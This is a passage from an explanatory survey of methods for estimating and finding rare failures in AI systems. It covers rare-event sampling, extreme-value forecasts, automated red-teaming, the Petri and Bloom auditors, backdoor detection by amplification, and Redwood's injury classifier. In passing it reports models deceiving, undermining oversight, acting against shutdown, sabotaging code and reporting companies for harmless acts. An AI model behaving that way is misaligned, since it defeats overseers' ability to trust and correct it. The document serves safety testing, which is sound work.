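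Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester groups the answers, but the grouping affects how much the estimate varies. In one experiment, a small story-writing model had about a one in 80,000 chance of continuing a prompt with a toxic story. Grouping answers by the model's activations early on and by the judge's score later was, at best, about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using the judge's score throughout was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random groups were worse still. The judge's score works poorly at the start because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will end.

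The average estimate from the best groupings was within 5% of the reference value, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 35% above it. But the reference value came from about a million ordinary samples, which at this failure rate contain only about 13 failures. The reference value could easily be wrong by a quarter or more, so this result does not clearly show which method is more accurate.

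The new method's estimates were also closer for Llama-3.1-8B in three categories of harmful request, where the probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. Ordinary sampling is a practical alternative at probabilities this high.

Grouping answers by activations has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the failure rate for another prompt from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused their old samples, the versions that used this grouping gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. Reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal model had been tuned to the old definition and seldom produced the stories that now counted as toxic. Developers revise their definitions of harm fairly often, so a method tied to one definition has to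 be started again each time.

### When the failure depends on the input

All of these methods estimate the chance of failure on a given query. For failures that depend mainly on the query, the tester has to estimate how often a dangerous query will occur.

Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using a setting simple enough that the estimates could be checked. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a language model produce a particular token. They used three very small models and made them deterministic, so that each input always produced the same next token. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and jumbled English words.

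To find the true rates, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They chose tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would probably miss most of these tokens.

Two of the methods use importance sampling on the inputs. They look for input tokens that make the target output more likely, sample those tokens more often and reweight the results. The first treats each position in the input separately, while the second can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

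The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the rate without finding any input that produces the target. In the main version, the tester records the model's activations just before its final output step and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. The tester then combines every first part with every second part, treating them as independent, and counts how many combinations would produce the target token.

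Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in both parts of the input, and each value occurs once in 1,000 inputs. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, the tester would expect to see each value about ten times but would probably never see both together. Combining every first part with every second part gives 100 million pairs, of which about 100 contain both values, so the estimated probability of failure is one in a million.

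The estimate is correct only if the parts are independent, and being uncorrelated does not guarantee that. As with paired safeguards, if the parts tend to take unusual values together, the true failure rate is higher than the estimate.

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and both were better than ordinary sampling. A cruder form of extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token.

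Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. If the search is too hard, the estimate is zero. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but anybody can estimate how often one appears by treating the output as random, which gives a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A real model might have a failure that is similarly hard to find and yet possible to estimate from its internal structure. (An estimate of this kind might also serve as a training target, with the developer adjusting the model to lower it.)

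*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a method called multilevel splitting to the same models and data. The method replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. If an event requires passing nine stages, and one in ten of the candidates that reach each stage pass it, the event's probability is one in a billion, but a tester can estimate each stage's pass rate from a modest sample.

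The candidates are sets of activations, scored by how close the target token is to being the model's choice. The method drops candidates that score below a threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly and raises the threshold, repeating until the target token is the model's choice. The final estimate is the product of the fractions of candidates that passed each stage. Because the method never searches for an actual input, it can produce an estimate even when importance sampling finds no input that produces the target token.

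Parulekar and Liu's results complicate Wu and Hilton's ranking. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero, so before applying it they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer would not have the true rates, because the method is supposed to estimate them.

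Estimates from multilevel splitting were closer to the true probability on average than those from recombining activations, but their errors varied more from token to token. When errors in both directions counted about equally, splitting did better on two of the models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because its estimates tended to be too high.

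Underestimating the probability of a catastrophic failure is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an underestimate might lead a developer to release an unsafe system. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer a method that tends to overestimate. But recombination overestimated most for the rarest events, so it could also make a very safe model look similar to a less safe one. Splitting draws activations from a fitted distribution. Some of its worst underestimates, especially on the hexadecimal strings, occurred because that distribution did not match the model's real activations at the extremes.

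Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic. A developer worried about one particular token could block it, while the failures that matter probably involve long answers or a series of actions. The experiments show that a rate far below one in 65,536 can leave measurable traces in 65,536 runs of a very small model, but it is unknown whether the same is true of a large model.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

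Anthropic's forecasting method starts from the probability that each query in a small set will elicit a failure, and predicts the highest such probability in a much larger set. It works even if no failures are observed in the small set. If the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000, risk is rising with the number of queries, and that trend may help predict the highest probability among 100,000.

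Simply continuing a tenfold rise would soon give probabilities above 100%. Anthropic therefore converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a straight line through the scores always corresponds to a valid probability.

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share becomes nearly a straight line at high scores:

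$$\ln S(\psi)=d-c\,\psi$$

with c greater than zero. The riskiest of n queries should have a score near the point that only one query in n exceeds, where S(ψ) = 1/n. Substituting this gives −ln n = d − cψ, and therefore

$$\psi_n=\frac{\ln n+d}{c}$$

The highest score rises in a straight line with ln n. Converting back to probabilities gives

$$-\ln p_n=K\,n^{-1/c}\qquad\text{where } K=e^{-d/c}$$

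Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. In the example, p rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, so −ln p shrinks by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase, the forecast is as follows.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
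| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 5.4% (forecast) |

Small changes in the measurements can change the forecast substantially. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had been measured at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 5.9%, almost three times as high. Anthropic fits its line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, so the forecast depends less on any one query, but it still depends on which queries happen to be in the set.

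The theory allows for other tails, where the scores would not follow this line. Anthropic supports its choice of tail by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and by checking whether the forecasts are right.

For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Anthropic made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. It tested two Claude models and the base models they were trained from. To save the compute that repeated sampling would take, it mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword.

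The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Anthropic's method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set risk level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
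| Chance of at least one failure overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell with larger evaluation sets, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

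The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. They therefore tended to overestimate risk, which is safer than underestimating it. The log-normal method relies mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic also tested cases in which no user was trying to cause harm. It gave a Claude model thousands of sets of instructions for jobs in sales, medicine and other fields, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Anthropic's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behavior when it can take actions.

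These tests extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000, because Anthropic needed to know the right answer to check the forecasts. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked a forecast that far out.

A fixed sentence also misses every other way of giving the same harmful information. Angell and colleagues could fill this gap, because their estimates cover any answer that the judge considers harmful. They applied extreme value theory to 30% of 7,725 reworded queries and accurately predicted the highest risk among the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were new versions of questions already in the evaluation set. Predicting the risk from new kinds of questions would be a harder test.

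*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* examines what happens when a new kind of question does appear. It shows mathematically that Anthropic's forecast normally tends to be too high, which is consistent with the figure of 34% underestimates. But the forecast can be too low if real use includes a rare type of input that causes many failures and the evaluation set contains no examples of it, because the highest scores then don't reflect those inputs.

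*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes the same approach and gives an example of failures it would miss. A type of prompt that appears about 100 times in ten billion uses would probably not appear at all in an evaluation of a million prompts. If the model always fails on this type, the developer should expect about 100 failures in those ten billion uses. The forecast would miss these failures even if the evaluation scores were low and lay exactly on a straight line.

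The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, a program repeatedly divides a large collection of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large set that stands in for deployment. It uses the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, measures the error, and adjusts the model to reduce it. In experiments with a password game and a simple simulated grid world, this made forecasts on new data substantially more accurate and preserved the models' ability to do their main task. The trained models were about as safe as those trained by ordinary methods, so the benefit was a more accurate estimate of the risk. The collection must still include the rare type of input, because otherwise the training has no forecasting error to correct.

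### What the estimates depend on

Clever sampling can save a lot of work, but it estimates how often the judge will report a failure, so the judge's mistakes distort the estimate. However many samples the tester takes, the estimate will not settle much below the judge's false alarm rate. Measuring low rates therefore requires a very accurate judge. In Pernice and Aranguri's test, a single false alarm in 100,000 answers would be enough to put a request in the wrong group. The judge can also miss failures, and Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that escape detection.

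The tester also has to know roughly what kind of failure to look for. Removing a model's tendency to refuse makes it more likely to answer dangerous questions, but there is no reason to expect this to reveal, say, a tendency to sabotage code under some unusual condition. For flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues needed examples of each behaviour before they could steer towards it. Weighted Ensemble sampling works without an unsafe model but requires early signs that an answer is heading towards failure. Anthropic's forecast requires an evaluation set that already contains the dangerous type of query, at least in a mild form. Most of these methods also require access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial systems often lack.

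A failure rate is defined only relative to a distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton knew their distribution exactly because they had defined it themselves. A developer could estimate one from records of past queries or a small trial, as Anthropic suggests. This may work well for ordinary users, whose habits change slowly, but it works much less well for attackers, who change their queries in response to the model's answers.

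## Finding failures on purpose

Premise 3 is that deliberate search can find the failures that random tests miss, and that a judge can recognise them. To help with training, the adversary has to produce inputs that cause real failures and that the system might plausibly receive in deployment. The inputs should also differ from one another, since a thousand versions of one question mostly expose one fault. A judge also has to be able to label the results, because developers have nothing to train on without those labels.

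These requirements conflict. An adversary that repeats whatever worked last time will cause many failures of one kind, and one that invents extreme situations will find failures that may never matter.

Red teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail, and people can do it by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 such attacks on Anthropic's early models. The models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they got larger, so each new failure takes more work to find. Ziegler and colleagues gave their human adversaries a tool that helped them rewrite text. Other researchers have tried to automate the adversary altogether.

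### Learning from weaker versions of a system

When a system rarely fails, an automated adversary has almost no failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by training the adversary on earlier versions of the system, which failed more often.

In one DeepMind experiment, a simulated humanoid had to stay on its feet, and a fall counted as a catastrophic failure. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, each starting from a random standing pose. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's whole training used. In the other experiment, an agent drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a catastrophic failure.

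The method has four steps.

1. During training, record each starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many new starting conditions at random and pick the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Run the finished agent from that condition. If it doesn't fail, go back to step 3.

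Scoring a starting condition takes very little computation, so the search runs the computationally intensive simulation only where failure looks likely. The table shows how much computation it typically takes to find one failure.

| Experiment | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes, 2.7 hours | 5 episodes, 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes, 77 hours | 33 episodes, 6 minutes |

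Across five agents in each experiment, the search needed a median of 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, it was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

In this setting, every starting condition comes from the normal distribution, so every failure the adversary finds could happen in ordinary use. The simulator also labels the results automatically. Testers of language models usually have neither advantage.

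The method assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. The search depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it picks the same starting conditions even if every probability is 100 times too high. But if the finished agent has a new fault, the records contain no examples of it, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would not be enough in that case.

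They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked much better than random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found no failures. The agent had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others. A developer who tests a repaired system only on its old failures could likewise miss the ones that remain.

### Language models that write test cases

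A person or a model has to write the inputs used to test a language model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions that might draw offensive replies from a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller model judged the replies.

In the simplest version, Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the start of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It produced half a million questions, and the judge flagged the replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. The researchers then tried to raise this rate by showing the question-writing model some successful questions, by training it on them, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new questions and is rewarded for each one that succeeds.

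Reinforcement learning pushed the rate above 40%, but the adversary now mostly exploited one weakness. 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

The objective itself encourages this. Suppose the adversary asks question x with probability π(x) and earns an average reward R(x) for it. Training maximises

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x)$$

If one question succeeds 50% of the time and a thousand others each succeed 49% of the time, an adversary rewarded only for its average success rate does best by asking only the first. Learning narrows its questions further. Because the adversary learns from the questions it asks, it repeats those that succeed early and rarely tries promising alternatives.

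Perez and colleagues counteracted this with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original distribution of questions, π₀. In a simplified version with a penalty of strength β, the best distribution is

$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

If two questions are equally likely at first and have rewards of 2 and 1, an adversary trained with a β of 1 ends up asking the higher-reward question 2.7 times as often as the other. With a β of 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. A strong penalty (a high β) preserves variety but limits how far the adversary can improve.

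With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries. But about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the simplest method. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models find different failures and that developers should use both.

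Some later adversaries start from the failure and work backwards to a prompt. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models to write prompts likely to produce a target behaviour. An investigator first learns to predict a prompt from its answer. Reinforcement learning then makes its prompts more effective, and a further stage pushes it towards strategies it has not used.

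The investigators had a 100% success rate on a subset of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and an 85% success rate at making models state falsehoods. These figures measure how good the search was, not how often ordinary users would see these failures.

Very rare behaviours are still a problem for this kind of training. If a prompt causes a failure once in a billion answers, the adversary will never be rewarded for finding that prompt and cannot learn to improve it. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce, a nonprofit lab that worked on the investigators, describes a method that solves this. The method uses a separate proposal model to calculate a lower bound on the target model's tendency to fail, and rewards the adversary for raising that bound.

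A bound of this type follows from importance sampling. In the same notation as before, if the proposal model gives only failing answers, then

$$\ln p\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,[\,\ln P(x)-\ln Q(x)\,]$$

because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. In the earlier example, where harmful answers A and B had probabilities of 0.006% and 0.004%, a proposal model that gives A three times out of four and B otherwise yields a bound of 0.0095%, just under the true 0.01%. If a change to the prompt makes a failure a thousand times more likely, from one in a billion to one in a million, the bound can register the improvement although the target has never been seen to fail. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page with an entry on Transluce, the lab has trained adversaries in this way against open models including Llama and Qwen.

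### Automated auditors

Many of the failures that worry AI safety researchers involve a series of actions, so a single question will not reveal them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates multi-step tests. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tools and documents the situation needs, and adapts to the target model's behaviour. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception and self-preservation.

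Petri's auditor is a prompted model that isn't trained to maximise a score. Researchers select for failures afterwards by reading the transcripts that the judge rated worst. In a pilot with 14 models, Anthropic used 111 seeds and five auditors, producing 555 transcripts per model. The transcripts included deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

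Petri mostly saves engineering time. Anthropic used it to recreate, in about 15 minutes, an experiment that had originally taken more than an afternoon. People still had to supply most of the ideas, because the models of the time could produce good variations on a human's idea but were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Petri may therefore never test for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

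*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that starts from a behaviour. The researcher specifies a behaviour, such as self-preservation, and Bloom generates scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Its main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. To check the method, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models secret instructions to adopt odd behaviours, one for each of ten tests, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Using 50 conversations per model, Bloom told the two models apart in nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often as the instructed one.

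Some developers now use these tools to help decide whether a model is fit for release. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and publishes these assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The UK government's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Simulated tasks also continue to reveal new problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

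Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* takes a different approach and looks for side effects of training. It compares the logits of a model before and after a stage of training, then exaggerates the change:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}}=\text{logits}_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}}-\text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

If training raised the score of a harmful word by 2 relative to the alternatives, setting α to 1 raises it by another 2, which multiplies the word's odds by about 7. The effect builds up over a whole answer.

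In one experiment, Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 30 after amplification. Another model had a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it repeat a hostile phrase whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the trigger, amplification made the phrase appear once in 50 answers instead of once in 5,000, so a tester could discover the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Goodfire points out that a perfectly hidden backdoor would have no effect without the trigger, and that the ones it tested were not perfectly hidden. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses similar amplification to look for behaviours that researchers have planted in models.

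Amplified answers come from an altered model that nobody intends to deploy. They give the tester a good idea of what to look for, but somebody still has to find inputs that make the real model fail.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor for importance sampling, to estimate how often each agent failed. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for driving. These reductions, 34-fold and 14-fold, are far smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportions.

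Other adversaries' success rates are even harder to interpret. Gopher's chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of one set of questions and over 40% of another, and neither figure applies to real users, who ask different questions. Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, and recommends it only for detection. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it, but Bloom measures how often the behaviour occurs in scenarios made up by a model. The result can also change substantially depending on which model plays out the scenarios. For one planted behaviour, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about 6 points with most models in that role, but 1 point with GPT-5.

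Adversarial training doesn't require knowing how often a failure occurs, because any failure found can be used as a training example, however rare it is. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs more than a list of failures, because the number found depends on the quality of the search as well as the system, and a weak search could miss every failure.

Search can still help a developer choose between systems. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, but 36 of them never failed under random testing, so it could not rank those 36. Their guided estimates quickly identified the weaker versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable as the one based on random testing.

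### Why the search is difficult

An adversary looks for inputs that the judge labels as failures, including ones it mislabels. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to a polite reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans. Random testing would seldom find such a mistake, but an adversary rewarded for high scores will exploit it repeatedly. If developers then train on the results, the system learns to avoid harmless answers.

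Careful human review would catch most such errors, but it is expensive. AI judges are cheaper and reasonably good at picking out transcripts worth reading. When Anthropic had a judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. The best judge Gupta and colleagues tested correlated at 0.86 with human scores over 40 transcripts. Anthropic found signs that GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did.

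Text is also harder to search than images. An adversary can change every pixel of a picture very slightly, using gradients to calculate which changes will do the most damage. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, so the adversary has to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, almost all of them gibberish. Gradient-based methods for text tend to produce meaningless strings, which is why Perez and colleagues preferred a language model as the adversary. It writes plausible questions, but they are limited to the kinds it tends to generate.

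Searches usually find more mild failures than severe ones. Goodfire published six answers to the marriage question, chosen at random from those its judge had labelled harmful. One told the user to get a gun, and the others were mostly bad relationship advice, such as recommending immediate divorce. An adversary that earns the same reward for both kinds of answer will concentrate on bad advice. According to *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), trained adversaries also tend to abandon topics where their attacks seldom succeed and move to easier ones. The abandoned topics may well include the most dangerous ones, if developers have defended those best. Raising the severity threshold for a reward would push the adversary towards worse failures, but rarer rewards would slow its learning.

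It is also hard to tell whether a collection of failures is diverse. Perez and colleagues measured how much the wording of their questions overlapped, and other measures gave similar results. But two questions can have no words in common and still expose the same fault. The number of different faults is what matters for training, and nobody can count them without understanding why each failure happened.

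Realism is a particular problem for simulated tasks, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Petri's auditors wrote messages dated 2024 for models trained on later data, and used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge one simulated transcript and one real one and asked which was the test. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time. Petri's coding scenarios fooled the judge 4.6% of the time, rising to 32.8% when the auditor could use system prompts, tools and code from real deployments.

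The same materials hardly helped in a scenario where the model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The simulation fooled the judge almost 0% of the time. A more detailed seed instruction raised this to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. The situation itself looked like a test. Some real conversations also looked like tests to the judge, which was more suspicious of genuine harmful requests than of ordinary coding work. This is discouraging for anyone looking for catastrophic failures, since most situations in which a model could do enormous damage are unusual.

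Greater realism can also hide failures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious and surrounded them with routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunity, so their better scores did not show that they were safer.

Finally, long tasks take a lot of computation to test. Perez and colleagues could test half a million questions because each needed only one short reply. A Petri transcript often runs to tens of thousands of tokens, and the pilot produced 555 per model, far too few to expect to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts. The auditor can save some computation by going back to the middle of a conversation instead of repeating the beginning, but this can't help much with a failure that develops gradually over a whole task.

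### The failures that remain

Even a good adversary has to stop somewhere. In 2018, Christiano asked what would happen if finding the Nth failure took 2ᴺ seconds.

| Failure | Time needed to find it |
|---|---|
| 10th | 17 minutes |
| 20th | 12 days |
| 30th | 34 years |
| 40th | 35,000 years |
| 50th | 36 million years |

If each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, a search a thousand times faster finds only about ten more. Under this assumption, a developer who searches for a year will find 24 failures. If use of the deployed system amounts to a thousand years of the same searching, it will reveal another ten. Christiano thinks some gap like this is inevitable, because the world is far more complex than any training procedure.

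The doubling is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true rate for a large AI system. In Butler and Finelli's repaired program, each remaining fault was similarly much rarer than the one before. Training may also make the remaining problems harder to find. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing agents on models with deliberately hidden behaviours, reports that adversarial training makes those behaviours harder to uncover.

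Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the contest is uneven. The adversary has to find every way in which the system could fail, while a catastrophe needs only one that the adversary missed. If a system has 100 separate faults and the adversary has a 99% chance of finding each, it has only a 37% chance of finding them all. (A missed fault does no harm if nothing in deployment ever triggers it, so the adversary's task is somewhat easier than this suggests.)

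Christiano proposes making the adversary's job easier. Developers could give it tools for inspecting the system's internal workings, or let it alter some of them directly. They could count the adversary as successful if it gets the system to reason in a way that would lead to catastrophe in other circumstances, so that it doesn't have to construct those circumstances. They could simplify what the system observes, since a short written report, for example, is much easier to fake convincingly than an hour of video. They could also use a team of AI systems as the adversary.

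Some of the methods above already apply this idea. Uesato and colleagues learn from agents that fail more often, Transluce rewards progress towards a failure before one occurs, and Goodfire exaggerates the effects of training. Each makes certain failures much easier to find, as long as those failures leave some trace in a weaker agent or in the model's probabilities.

Shah accepted that an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure that matters, but he thought it would be much harder to know that it had found them all.

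## The injury classifier project of 2022

Redwood Research's experiment with machine-written fiction was the first direct test of this argument on language models. The team wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury, whatever input it received. Fictional injuries are harmless, but the team used them to represent catastrophic behaviour by a future system.

### The task and the filter

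The system reads three sentences from a story and has to write a fourth in which no one is injured. It fails if, on the most natural reading, a living person or animal is injured in the new sentence, or the sentence reveals that an existing injury is worse than the earlier ones suggested. Illness, death and any injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut all count. A character can be wounded in the first three sentences, as long as the fourth doesn't make the injury worse.

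People without special training can recognise an injury, but no simple program can check for one. Ziegler told Filan that this makes the task more realistic. With an automatic check, the team might have been tempted to consult the judge far more often than a developer could in practice.

The system uses two models. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo fine-tuned on fan fiction, writes the sentences. The classifier, which has 304 million parameters, processes each passage and estimates the probability that the new sentence contains an injury. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. After 100 rejected sentences, it stops and outputs nothing. The adversarial training changed only the classifier.

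(By mistake, the generator learned from only the alphabetical beginning of the archive, so its stories feature the teenage spy Alex Rider unusually often. Ziegler accepts that the random tests may therefore have covered a narrow range of injuries.)

A lower threshold blocks more injuries, but it also blocks more harmless sentences. To find out how low the threshold could go, Ziegler and colleagues had contractors compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones and say which were better, with a tie counting as half a win for each. A score of 50% means the two are equally good. The team chose the lowest threshold at which it could be confident of a score above 48%. This was about 0.2%, so the filter blocked any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above roughly one in 500.

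At that threshold, the final classifier blocked 24.5% of harmless snippets (a passage plus its new sentence). The sentences it let through still scored 49.4% for quality, too close to 50% to count as a measurable loss.

Other tasks might not allow such a strict filter. A story can continue in many equally good ways, so losing a quarter of them does little harm. Filan contrasted this with Go, where only a few moves are good, and Ziegler agreed that the filter would probably do more harm on such tasks. The team also judged quality only one sentence at a time, and Ziegler suspects that a longer story would become boring if the filter steered every sentence away from injury.

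### Three rounds of attacks

The team trained the baseline classifier on ordinary story snippets, searching for suggestive words to find more snippets with injuries. For example, "sliced" was a good sign of injury if "sword" appeared nearby and "bread" did not. The team then collected adversarial examples in three rounds.

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, watching the classifier's score as they worked.
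2. GPT-3 paraphrased existing snippets, changing names and details, and people labelled the results that had got past the classifier. This added 12,514 snippets.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious snippets to lower their scores while keeping the injury. A software tool highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 snippets.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on the data collected so far. Each of the four classifiers had 166,210 labelled training snippets, because the team removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added, so a later classifier could not do better just by having more data. Adversarial rounds supplied about 11% of the final classifier's training data.

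People did most of this work because an automated adversary would have needed an automated judge. Ziegler said that if another model could reliably spot the injuries that the classifier missed, the team should have used that model as the classifier. The team tried rewarding a language model for writing snippets on which two classifiers disagreed, but the snippets lacked variety and were often harmless ones that one classifier had wrongly flagged.

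In announcing its results in May 2022, the team argued that a trained adversary was unlikely to work. It reasoned that an adversary and a classifier built from the same base model start with roughly the same information, so the classifier could have learned to recognise any injury that the adversary can reliably write. Filan objected that people label the adversary's attempts, which adds new information. Ziegler conceded that the argument was "a little bit overstated" and that such an adversary could be a good way to explore, though he still did not expect it to produce failures reliably. The team later added a note saying that it no longer fully stood by this part of the announcement.

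### The random test

The team tested the classifiers on random snippets and on new attacks. Ziegler loosely relates the two tests to two strategies a system with hidden aims could use. It could misbehave at random, but too rarely for anyone to notice during training, or it could wait for a situation clearly different from training.

For the random test, the team collected 100,033 new snippets, each labelled by at least two people. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury. The last column of the table shows estimates of how often the generator and filter together would output an injury, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

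| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets blocked | Failures per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With manual examples | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

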